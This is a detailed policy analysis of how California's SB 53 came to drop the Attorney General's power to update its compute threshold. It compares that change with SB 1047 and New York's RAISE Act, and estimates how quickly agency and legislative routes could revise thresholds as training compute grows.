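The Senate passed SB 53 37–0 on 28 May 2025, when the bill gave no one the power to update its scope. Wiener added that power for the Attorney General on 8 July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then approved the bill 10–0, after its staff had written in favour of the power. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills cost the state, approved it 11–1. The 2 September version raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and the Assembly's floor analysis of that version still lists the power among the bill's main provisions.

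The bill had ample support in committee while it still included the power to update the definition. This does not show how the full Assembly would have voted or whether Newsom would have signed the bill, but it makes it less likely that legislators themselves turned against the power.

Committee staff warned on 11 September that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions, because the amendments had gone into print late the previous week. The official lists of supporters and opponents are therefore poor evidence of how anyone reacted to the removal of the power to update the definition.

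### What the opponents asked for

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One removed the Attorney General's power. Others dropped the requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The staff did not record which opponent asked for which change.

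The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to the power in a joint letter in July. They warned that a compute threshold could soon become obsolete, but doubted the Attorney General's expertise and complained that the power gave away the Legislature's authority over major policy decisions.

Those complaints call for different remedies. If expertise had been the only problem, legislators could have given the Department of Technology the binding power. They moved the task there but also made it advisory, which addresses the complaint about legislative authority. The enacted design resembles the yearly committee review that the trade groups had suggested, except that a department does the review and no committee has to consider the result.

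The rest of the July letter also matches the September text on several points.

| The trade groups' position in July | The bill by 5 September |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General should not have unchecked power to decide whom the law covers | The Department of Technology advises, and the Legislature decides |
| The bill needs a definition of a "frontier" model | It has one, and most duties apply only to such models |
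| "Catastrophic risk" is too broad | The harm must come from a single incident, with new exclusions such as publicly available information |
| Whistleblower rules should not treat contractors as employees | The new protections cover employees only |
| The ban on false statements needs an intent standard | It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Companies should have 60 days to correct a violation | No such period |
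| Scope should depend on a model's risk, not the developer's size | The heavier duties still depend on revenue |

This pattern strengthens the staff's account. Legislators granted much of what the trade groups had asked for in July, and removing the update power was one of many concessions. By September the three groups no longer mentioned that power, as one would expect if the amendment had satisfied them on that point. They thanked Wiener for the improvements and argued about penalties, trade secrets, whistleblowers and developer size. They still opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further.

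The legislative record contains less about the other opponents. The Chamber of Progress, a separate trade association, criticised the definition of catastrophic risk and the burden of the safety protocols, but its printed letter did not object to the update power. It wanted a threshold based on capabilities and uses, which the Attorney General could have moved towards under the July draft. For several other opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association, the analyses list only the names. The documented objection to the power therefore comes from one letter, although the state's main business lobby signed it.

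One of the September changes widened the law. Under the 2 September text of SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue had no duties as a developer. The 5 September text required every developer of a frontier model to publish a short report at release and to report serious incidents. This partly met the trade groups' complaint that the bill ignored small but capable developers. The July draft had barred the Attorney General from extending duties to smaller developers by regulation.

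### Supporters who did not fight for it

The bill's sponsors had argued for the power. In the letter that Senate floor staff printed on 12 September, the Secure AI Project and its allies presented it as a way to follow the Working Group's advice on keeping thresholds current. By then the letter was out of date, and the bill no longer contained the power or the audits. The sponsors still backed the bill, evidently because they thought the remaining disclosure duties were worth having.

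Anthropic took no position on the update power in its letter of support. The company praised the bill's focus on large developers and its preference for disclosure over technical mandates. It was on the committee's list of supporters in September but not in July. The amendments may have helped persuade it, or it may have taken longer to decide.

Anthropic's influence on a different part of the definition is easier to trace. When Wiener agreed in July to a revenue threshold of $100 million, committee staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposed transparency framework.

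### What Newsom objected to in 2024

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when summarising the bill. He did not criticise the Board or discuss the agency's duty to revise the compute threshold.

Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it judged models by size. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also complained that it ignored how people used a system, such as in high-risk settings or to make critical decisions, so a large model would have had to meet strict standards even for basic functions.

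An agency with SB 1047's powers could not have fixed any of this, because it could change only the compute numbers. That is an argument for a broader power to update the law. The 2025 draft partly broadened the power by letting the Attorney General use measures other than compute, but it still confined the law to well-resourced companies.

Newsom also wrote that "Adaptability is critical" and that a regulatory framework has to keep pace with the technology. He wanted it to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. In 2025, the Senate's floor analysis reported that he had stressed the need for rules that could evolve, and the Appropriations Committee's staff summarised the veto as an objection to regulating only the largest models without regard to their use.

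The enacted review gives Newsom part of what he asked for. A state department will study the evidence every year, but its findings will not automatically change the law.

A weaker version of the veto explanation is harder to dismiss. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, so he had good reason to remove anything that might provoke another, and a governor's staff can object in private. But nothing in the veto message suggests that Newsom disliked agency updating, and he closed by promising to work on a path forward that included "legislation and regulation". If "regulation" meant rules written by agencies, he had accepted them in principle, but the word is too general to prove that he did.

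### What the Working Group recommended

The Working Group asked policymakers to make sure that "mechanisms exist" to update the numbers in a threshold and to replace the measures themselves. In the passages that committee staff put before legislators, it did not say who should do this. A yearly report to the Legislature could count as such a mechanism, so the enacted law arguably follows the advice.

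The enacted law follows the rest of the advice less closely. The trade groups quoted another passage from the same report, which calls for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". A threshold that only a new law can change is not readily updated by ordinary standards. The Working Group's example, the European Union's AI Act, also supports giving a regulator binding power. The act gives its regulator a choice of measures and creates a scientific panel that can issue alerts about dangerous models that the numerical thresholds miss.

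Wiener's office wrote that the Working Group had recommended the Attorney General's power, a claim that went further than the passages on updating in the group's report. The sponsors were more careful and acknowledged that the report did not endorse any particular legislation. After the change, committee staff described the Department of Technology's review as part of a bill inspired by the same report. Because people cited the report for the binding power in July and for the advisory review in September, its recommendation cannot explain why the Legislature moved from one to the other.

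Legislators also departed from the Working Group's advice in another part of the definition. The Working Group had concluded that training compute, if lawmakers used it at all, might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserved closer attention. The committee responded in July by adding a revenue test. But the Working Group had warned against general tests of a developer's size because they can miss small companies with influential models, as DeepSeek's example suggested, and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The trade groups quoted both reasons in their September letter.

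SB 53 avoids the second problem because a large retailer has no duties unless it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The first problem remains, since a small developer with a very capable model is exempt from the heavier duties. Legislators therefore used the Working Group's report as one of several sources and set its advice aside when they preferred another approach.

### The state's cost estimates

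In August the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year, rising later to $2 million a year. Although these costs would be a plausible reason to shrink the Attorney General's role, deleting the update power could not have lowered the estimate, because it included no cost for rewriting the definition. Staff may have left that task out because the Attorney General was not required to do it.

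The timing also makes cost an unlikely reason for the change. The committee that reviews bills' costs approved SB 53 with the power to update the definition in it, and the power was still there on 2 September. Three days later, the Assembly replaced that optional power with a required annual review, which would be an unlikely way to save money. Legislators received no estimate of what the change would save, and the Assembly's floor analysis of the 5 September text repeated the August figures.

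### A smaller role for the Attorney General

The 5 September amendments moved two jobs from the Attorney General, who is elected separately from the Governor, to offices in the Governor's administration. Incident reports went to the Office of Emergency Services, and the advisory review of the law's scope went to the Department of Technology. The Attorney General still receives employees' reports of danger and remains the official who can sue.

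The Governor's side also gained information. The July draft required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. By September, only the larger companies had to report on this risk, by sending confidential summaries of their assessments to the Office of Emergency Services. An administration that wanted to keep AI regulation in its own hands would have had reason to welcome all of this.

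If the administration wanted control over the law's scope, though, the change is strange, because SB 1047 would have let the Governor's own agency set the threshold. The administration would have done better to ask for that power back than to accept a role writing reports. The change makes more sense if the aim was to stop the Attorney General from widening the law, which would also have suited the trade groups.

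Staff did write down a practical reason for part of the transfer. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. It proposed that developers report such threats to law enforcement within 24 hours, and worried that decision-makers elsewhere in government would not see the incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services was a natural place for the reports because it already houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates cybersecurity information for the state.

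These doubts concerned emergencies, and speed of response matters little for a definition that officials would revisit once a year. The control explanation for withdrawing the power to update the definition is still inferred from who gained and who lost. It is also compatible with the documented explanation, because the trade groups had objected to the Attorney General in particular.

### New York's regulator

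New York is a partial test of whether industry pressure always leaves a state with a regulator that can only advise. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without giving anyone the power to update its scope. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

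The amendments took much of their wording from SB 53, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. They also added a regulator that California does not have.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue thresholds | 10^26 operations and $500 million, set in the statute | The same |
| Who recommends updates | Department of Technology | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
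| First report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the report covers | Whether and how to update three definitions | Incidents, other safety information and "recommended updates", if any, to the whole act |
| Evidence the reporting body receives by right | None from developers | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and ownership details |
| Funding for the work | General state funds, with no published estimate for the review | Charges on the large frontier developers |
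| General power to make rules | None | Yes |

The law firm's summary calls the new office's power to make rules under New York's RAISE Act "broad". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also describes a grant of rulemaking authority to the office. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from a publisher of insurance reference material, the office may adopt rules to implement the act as needed.

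A power to implement a statute does not normally include a power to rewrite it. The act itself sets the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, so the office probably could not change either by regulation. The duty to recommend updates also suggests this, since the office would have little need to recommend a change that it could make alone. The office could still affect coverage in borderline cases, for example by explaining how to count compute or when a model operates "in part" in New York. Such a rule might matter as much to a developer near the threshold as a change in the number.

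So New York legislators were willing to create a regulator that writes rules for AI companies, but like California's legislators, they kept the power to set the thresholds. Hochul's complaint about specificity resembles the trade groups' complaints about vague definitions in California, yet the resulting agencies differ greatly in power, so such objections evidently do not have to lead to a purely advisory body.

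New York is weaker evidence about the update power itself. Its original bill had no such power to withdraw, and the amendments added a yearly review. Because New York adopted California's definitions, its fixed thresholds do not show that it independently judged that legislators should decide the law's scope.

The comparison is more useful for showing how much an advisory office can do when legislators equip it. New York's office will have incident reports in its own files when it writes its recommendations. If the office lets developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, they must still send it copies of the incident reports that the federal rule requires. California has no such requirement. New York legislators also named the people who must receive the office's report, including the chairs and senior minority members of two technology committees, but did not require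 those committees to act on it.

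## How long each route to a new threshold takes

A California agency must follow a long procedure before its regulations bind anyone, while the Legislature can change the threshold within a year if it wants to. This weakens the main practical argument for letting an agency make the change, which is that it would be faster.

### The agency route

California's Administrative Procedure Act governs how state agencies make regulations unless another statute makes an exception. SB 1047 made none, so the Government Operations Agency would have had to complete the whole procedure for every yearly revision. The California Office of Administrative Law, which reviews other agencies' regulations before they take effect, explains the steps in *Why do agencies adopt regulations?*

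1. The agency gathers evidence and drafts the text, a statement of its reasons and an estimate of the costs. If the proposal is complex, it must also consult the people it would regulate, though no court will check that it did.
2. It publishes a notice in the California Regulatory Notice Register. It then has one year to finish.
3. The public has at least 45 days to comment in writing. Anyone who asks at least 15 days before the period closes can make the agency hold a hearing.
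4. If the agency changes the substance of the text, or decides to rely on a new document, it must allow at least 15 more days for comments. A change that nobody could have foreseen from the notice needs a new notice and another 45 days.
5. The agency summarises the comments and answers each one.
6. It sends the file to the Office of Administrative Law, which has 30 working days to approve or reject the regulation.
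7. An approved regulation goes to the Secretary of State and normally takes effect on the next of four dates in the year. Regulations filed from September to November take effect on 1 January, and those filed from December to February on 1 April.

SB 1047 did not specify when in the rulemaking process the Board of Frontier Models had to approve a regulation. The agency would have done best to seek approval before sending the file to the office for review, because a later rejection would have wasted that review and any change made to satisfy the Board would have required another round of comments.

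Regulations with large economic effects take longer. The California Department of General Services' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for Major Regulations* (2014) reprints the rules for these. A regulation is "major" if its costs or its benefits to Californian businesses and individuals will exceed $50 million in any 12 months. The agency must then assess the regulation's effects on such things as jobs and investment, and send the assessment to the Department of Finance at least 60 days before publishing the notice, or 90 days if it did not list the regulation with that department by 1 February.

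It is unclear whether a new compute threshold would have been a major regulation. The agency has to compare a regulation with what would happen without it, so a first regulation that confirmed the 10^26 threshold would have cost nothing. Lowering the threshold would have brought a few more models under the law, and their audits and safety protocols might have cost less than $50 million a year. But the rules also count indirect costs, and the cost of a single delayed release by a leading company could have exceeded that amount. A large increase in the threshold could also have qualified, because the savings to companies no longer covered by the law would have counted as benefits.

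To take effect on 1 January 2027, the regulation would have had to reach the Secretary of State by 30 November 2026, and the Office of Administrative Law would have needed the file by mid-October. If the agency took a month to answer comments and revise the text, then held one 15-day comment round and gave the Board two weeks, it would have had to publish its notice around 1 July. A major regulation would have needed its economic assessment by early May. The agency would therefore have chosen its threshold in the spring, and could have used evidence from the summer only by reopening the comments. It would then have had to start on the next year's threshold almost at once, with its yearly audit rules and guidance due on the same date.

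### How long one rulemaking took

The California Privacy Protection Agency recently completed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and insurance companies. Its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments* gives the dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | The agency invites preliminary comments |
| May 2024 | It holds public sessions on its drafts |
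| 22 November 2024 | It publishes the formal notice |
| 19 February 2025 | It holds a second hearing, having extended the comment period |
| 9 May 2025 | It publishes a revised text, with comments open until 2 June |
| 24 July 2025 | Its board adopts the rules |
| 22 September 2025 | The Office of Administrative Law approves them |
| 1 January 2026 | They take effect |

The formal procedure took ten months from notice to approval. The rules took effect more than three months later. The whole process took almost three years from the first invitation to comment.

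A compute threshold should be quicker to set than the privacy rules were. *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025) reports that those rules covered several subjects and drew hundreds of comments. SB 1047 required two numbers. But a few companies would have had a great deal of money at stake in those numbers, and lawyers ready to contest every step.

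The Government Operations Agency's other work on AI gives a rough idea of its pace. In September 2026 Newsom ordered it to speed up work on two new laws on checking AI systems. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the organisations that will do the checking, and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on a registry of auditors. Those deadlines are about seven and fourteen months after the order. Twelve months is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a regulation changing the threshold would take, from the arrival of new evidence to the new number taking effect.

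### Emergency regulations

An agency can skip most of the procedure in an emergency, meaning a situation that calls for immediate action to avoid serious harm to public peace, health, safety or general welfare. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *What is the emergency rulemaking process?*, the agency must give specific facts supported by substantial evidence, and speculation or convenience is not enough. If the agency knew of the problem in time to use the regular procedure, it must explain why it did not.

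The public then normally has five days to comment, and the office has ten days to decide. An emergency regulation usually takes effect as soon as the office files it and lasts 180 days. The agency can renew it twice for 90 days each, so it has just under a year to make the regulation permanent through the regular procedure.

SB 1047 did not declare in advance that its regulations were emergencies, as a statute may do, so the agency would have had to prove an emergency for each one. A forecast that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would soon become dangerous would probably have been rejected as speculation. Tests showing that a model already on sale gave real help in making a pathogen might have been enough. Even then, the Board would have had to approve the regulation, which would not have covered the model if its training compute cost less than $100 million.

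### The legislative route

The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) lists 7 December 2026 as the start of the next two-year session, more than three weeks before the Department of Technology's first report is due. The two houses jointly set most of their deadlines each year, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, so the later 2027 dates below are estimates based on recent years.

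| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Legislators can introduce bills | From 7 December 2026 |
| The department's first report is due | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline to introduce a bill | About 19 February 2027 |
| Fiscal committees finish with bills in the first house | Late May |
| Deadline for both houses to pass a bill | Mid-September |
| Deadline for the Governor to sign or veto it | Mid-October |
| The new law takes effect | 1 January 2028 |

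The deadline for introducing bills in 2026 was 20 February, according to the California Child Care Resource & Referral Network's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar*. The California Legislature's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) set the fiscal committee deadline at 23 May. SB 53 followed a similar timetable. Wiener introduced it in early January 2025, Newsom signed it less than nine months later, and it took effect three months after that.

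The department's report would arrive about seven weeks before the deadline for new bills. A legislator who missed that deadline could still amend an existing AI bill. Legislators rewrote SB 53's update clause twice between July and September 2025, so they could plausibly insert a new compute threshold in late summer and have it in force by January. A bill that stalled in 2027 could continue into 2028, but it would then ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2029.

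An urgency bill is faster because it takes effect as soon as it becomes law. RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026), a notice from an association of rural counties, mentions this exception to the usual January date. The state constitution allows urgency bills only for laws immediately necessary to preserve public peace, health or safety. The bill must state the facts that make it urgent and pass each house by a two-thirds vote, which requires 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators.

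SB 53 passed the Senate with 37 votes in May 2025 and the Assembly with 59 that September, so AI legislation can attract majorities of that size. It is less clear whether a new threshold could. Raising the threshold might meet little resistance, but it would be hard to call relief for companies urgent. Lowering it to cover a dangerous model would fit the constitutional test for urgency much better, but the newly covered companies would have strong reason to oppose it.

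The Governor can also call a special session. Bills passed in one need only an ordinary majority and take effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Newsom floated a special session on AI in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Legislators are likely to consider an AI bill early in 2027 in any case. In November 2026, two months after Newsom asked for advice, an expert panel recommended independent testing of models and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). None of the measures that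 Jefferson Public Radio lists would change the compute threshold, but a bill adding them to SB 53 could also change it.

### The same evidence on both routes

Suppose researchers publish reliable figures on the largest training runs on 1 July 2026, and the state wants its threshold to keep pace with them. Under SB 53, the department includes the figures in its report by 1 January 2027. The Legislature passes a bill in September 2027, and the new threshold takes effect on 1 January 2028, 18 months after the figures were published. An agency that took 12 months to adopt a rule would have its threshold in force on 1 July 2027.

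If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(m/12) in m months. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year, which is about elevenfold in 18 months (5^1.5 ≈ 11.2). Heim and Koessler's estimate of fourfold annual growth gives eightfold growth over the same period. The table also includes a twofold annual rate to represent a sharp slowdown, which several industry leaders endorsed in September 2026, according to CalMatters.

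| How the number changes | In force | Lag in months | Growth at 2× a year | At 4× | At 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation finished in six months | 1 January 2027 | 6 | 1.4× | 2× | 2.2× |
| Urgency bill signed in the spring | 1 April 2027 | 9 | 1.7× | 2.8× | 3.3× |
| Regulation taking a year | 1 July 2027 | 12 | 2× | 4× | 5× |
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 18 | 2.8× | 8× | 11× |
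| Ordinary bill passed in 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 30 | 5.7× | 32× | 56× |
| Ordinary bill passed in 2029 | 1 January 2030 | 42 | 11× | 128× | 280× |

The growth rate affects the result more than whether an agency or the Legislature sets the threshold, if both act promptly. A threshold set by an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would be out of date by a factor of 2.8 at twofold annual growth and 11 at fivefold growth. The bill takes six months longer than a one-year regulation, which multiplies the error by 1.4 at twofold growth and by 2.2 at fivefold growth.

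Even that six-month advantage is uncertain. SB 1047 called for a regulation once a year, and an agency on a January schedule could easily have finished drafting its 2027 number before the July figures appeared. Its next number would have come on 1 January 2028, the same day the statute would take effect. An agency that took as long as the privacy regulator did from its first call for comments would have finished well after an ordinary bill. A determined Legislature could be faster than either, since a late amendment in 2027 could use evidence only four months old when the law took effect.

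Legislators could also allow for the delay by setting a threshold suited to the date it takes effect. If they assumed fivefold annual growth over 18 months and the true rate was fourfold, the threshold would be 40% too high, which is tolerable. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the threshold would be about four times as high as it should be, and the law might miss companies it was meant to cover.

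The much larger errors in the last two rows of the table come from years in which the Legislature passes nothing. SB 1047 would have required the agency to decide every year. With numbers drafted each spring and replaced each January, the evidence behind the threshold would usually have been between 8 and 20 months old. SB 53 requires a yearly report, which the Legislature can ignore, so nothing limits how old the number may get. The 10^26 threshold dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. If it is still in force in January 2028, it will predate about a 300-fold increase in the size of the largest training runs, assuming fourfold growth a year, or about an 800-fold increase, assuming fivefold growth.

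### What developers need to know, and when

A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but the calculation is useful only if the developer also knows which threshold will apply. This mattered most under SB 1047 because several of its duties began before training.

Because the bill had no transitional rule, a lower threshold could have covered models partway through training as well as finished ones. If a developer had begun training a model in November 2026, the bill could have covered it from 1 January 2027, too late for the developer to prepare before training began.

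Under the slow procedure, on the schedule above, developers would have seen a proposed number about six months before it took effect, though the final number might not have been settled until a month before. The agency could have asked for a later effective date, which would have been the easiest way to protect training runs already under way. An emergency regulation would have given developers a few weeks' warning at most.

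Short notice does less harm under SB 53. If the Legislature lowered the threshold, a company that had already trained a model above the new level would become a frontier developer on the day the change took effect. It would then have to report critical safety incidents, but it would have to publish the brief transparency report only when it released a new or substantially modified model. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would also need a published safety framework that covered its older models. If the bill were signed in mid-October and took effect on 1 January, the company would have about eleven weeks to write the framework, or longer if it had been tracking the bill before it was signed.

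Raising the threshold also requires a decision about older models. Under SB 1047, the yearly audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have applied only to covered models and their derivatives. If the agency had raised the threshold above a model's training compute, those duties would have lapsed while customers were still using the model. The agency would have had to weigh that loss each time it raised the threshold to keep up with the leading models. SB 53 has the same gap, but it matters less because the law's duties are lighter.

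The November 2026 recommendations would make advance notice of a new threshold important again. According to Newsroom America, they call for independent testing through all stages of training, which a developer cannot arrange for a run it has already finished. Some of the proposed standards would apply to all AI developers, regardless of the compute threshold. For the rest, a bill could use the threshold in force on the day training began.

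That rule is simple, but a developer could evade it by starting a run early to lock in a favourable threshold and then adding to the same model for a year, since SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later modifications towards the compute total. A bill could prevent most of this by applying the start-date rule only to duties that fall due before or during training. Release and incident reports would follow the current threshold.

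## Four kinds of model that test the designs

A compute threshold fits four kinds of model badly: a very capable model trained with little compute, an ordinary model trained with a lot, a model improved after its original training run, and a large model trained by a developer with few customers. The result for each differs under SB 1047 as passed, SB 53 as enacted, and the Attorney General draft of SB 53 with the revenue test that Senator Wiener accepted in July 2025.

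### A capable model trained far below the threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason through problems. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that the model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so the V3 run took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold in both bills. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip and leaving out earlier experiments.

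In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave four examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Training R1 took far fewer than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic says Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took fewer. The bill's definition therefore excluded at least two of the committee's four examples.

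Developers have continued to release efficient models. In January 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest models that anyone could download at the time. Moonshot had trained the model's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5, with 32 billion parameters in use. The same calculation gives 5.9 × 10^24 operations before reinforcement learning. To pass 10^26, Moonshot would have had to use 16 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for everything before it.

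Published rates of efficiency gain can be used to estimate how soon today's strongest capabilities could be trained with about as much compute as V3. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^24 after about three years. The same drop would take 18 months at a tenfold rate, the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and ten months at the sixtyfold rate. An ordinary California bill can need 18 months to turn new evidence into a new threshold, and at the median rate the compute requirement would fall thirtyfold in that time. These rates come from benchmark scores, and the compute needed for a dangerous task such as making a pathogen may not fall at the same speed.

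SB 1047 would not have covered V3, and the Government Operations Agency could not have changed that. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^24 operations, the bill would still have excluded V3 because its training cost only about an eighteenth of the $100 million floor.

Even without the floor, lowering the threshold would have been a poor way to reach such models, because compute alone cannot distinguish an efficient new model from a mediocre older one trained with the same amount. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 (90% interval). A threshold low enough to cover V3 would have covered all of them, including many that were neither efficient nor especially capable.

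The Attorney General could have separated them with a definition based on capabilities, which the draft allowed. To cover DeepSeek, the Attorney General could have cited the committee's description of R1 as a frontier model. DeepSeek would also have had to count as "well-resourced", which was arguable because a Chinese hedge fund had financed it. The draft's one-way limit would have excluded a poorer company with an equally capable model.

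SB 53 does not cover V3 or Kimi K2.5. The Department of Technology can recommend a capability test, but only the Legislature can adopt one. None of the three definitions excludes foreign companies, though California would find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

### When 10^26 no longer marks the frontier

The version of SB 53 that Wiener put before the Assembly on 8 July 2025 included a finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier of foundation model development" and reaches only highly resourced developers. Amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed for the 16 July hearing deleted the finding, and the enacted law contains no such finding.

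The same committee analysis cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which projected that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by 2026 as in 2023, and about 10,000 times as much by 2030. Staff had put the leading models of 2024 at around 10^25 operations. If that figure also holds for 2023, the projection implies about 10^27 operations in 2026 and 10^29 in 2030. A model that just passed the threshold in 2030 would then have used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest model.

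Nobody knows exactly how many models exceed 10^26 operations, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. The median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028 is also uncertain, but even the low end of its 90% interval is 45. The same paper considers a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. The number of new models covered would be far steadier, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

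Whether 81 covered models would be too many depends on the purpose of the law. If better methods triple what each operation achieves every year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 would match one trained with about 9 × 10^26 operations using 2026 methods, but it would be far behind the leading models of 2028. A law aimed at the leading models should drop it, while a law aimed at a fixed level of danger may have more reason to cover it than to cover a model trained with 10^26 operations today.

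SB 1047's final text aimed at models posing significant risk, so the agency could not have raised the threshold merely because leading developers had begun training larger models. It would have needed evidence that models just above 10^26 operations no longer posed such a risk. The cost floor would have excluded some of these models without any agency decision, because a model needs more compute to reach the floor as compute prices fall. Fewer companies would then have had heavy duties, but the reduction would have depended on compute prices rather than on how dangerous the models were.

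The Attorney General draft suited a threshold that moves with the largest training run. The Attorney General could have adopted the one-tenth rule, provided that it left out companies without substantial resources. The rule has a drawback under the draft's practicality tests, because a developer would need to know the compute of the world's largest run, which a competitor may not have published. The Attorney General could have avoided this by publishing a fixed figure each year. But the draft did not require the Attorney General to update the definition, so the 10^26 threshold could have stayed in force indefinitely.

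Under the Attorney General draft, the growing number of models would also have mattered less than the number of companies, because a developer needed only one model above the threshold to qualify as a "large developer."

SB 53 counts both. A company becomes a frontier developer with its first model above 10^26 operations, and every new model above that threshold needs a release report. A small company can include this short report in the documentation it publishes anyway. The larger problem is the $500 million revenue test. Few companies outside the AI industry would now spend about $100 million on compute for a single model. If that cost falls a lot, a bank or a retailer could train one as an experiment and immediately take on the duties of a large frontier developer, because its existing business brings in enough revenue.

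SB 53's requirement to have trained a frontier model addresses the Working Group's worry about such companies only while training one remains expensive. The department could recommend counting only AI revenue, which would fit its instruction to keep the definition focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier, but the Legislature would have to pass the change.

### Gains that come after the original run

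OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. OpenAI published neither total, so this is an outside estimate. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI could improve a model more cheaply by expanding the reinforcement learning that follows the original training run than by enlarging that run, and had done so with a smaller model. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. Even a temporary drop could take a company's best model below a fixed threshold.

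SB 53 partly deals with this by counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls cumulative compute. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model even though neither stage passes the threshold alone. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that later training added too little to be worth counting. Their advice fits the models of that year better than models whose developers use much of their compute after the original run.

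The July draft had a similar rule but did not say whose modifications counted. The enacted text counts those that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This makes it clearer that a company does not have to count changes its customers make to a model after release.

SB 1047 left unclear whether reinforcement learning counted toward the 10^26 threshold. Its separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning applied only to models that the bill already covered. In the example above, the original run would have fallen short of 10^26, so reinforcement learning could not have triggered the fine-tuning rule. The developer could have argued that the 10^26 threshold counted only initial training, since the bill called it the "initial compute threshold". The Attorney General could have replied that the developer had trained the model with all 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The agency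 could perhaps have settled this in its first regulation.

Even SB 53's broader rule leaves out the compute used to run a model. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can often get better results by letting it work longer or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't training. A company could make a model substantially more capable by using 100 times as much compute on each answer, without raising the model's total under SB 53.

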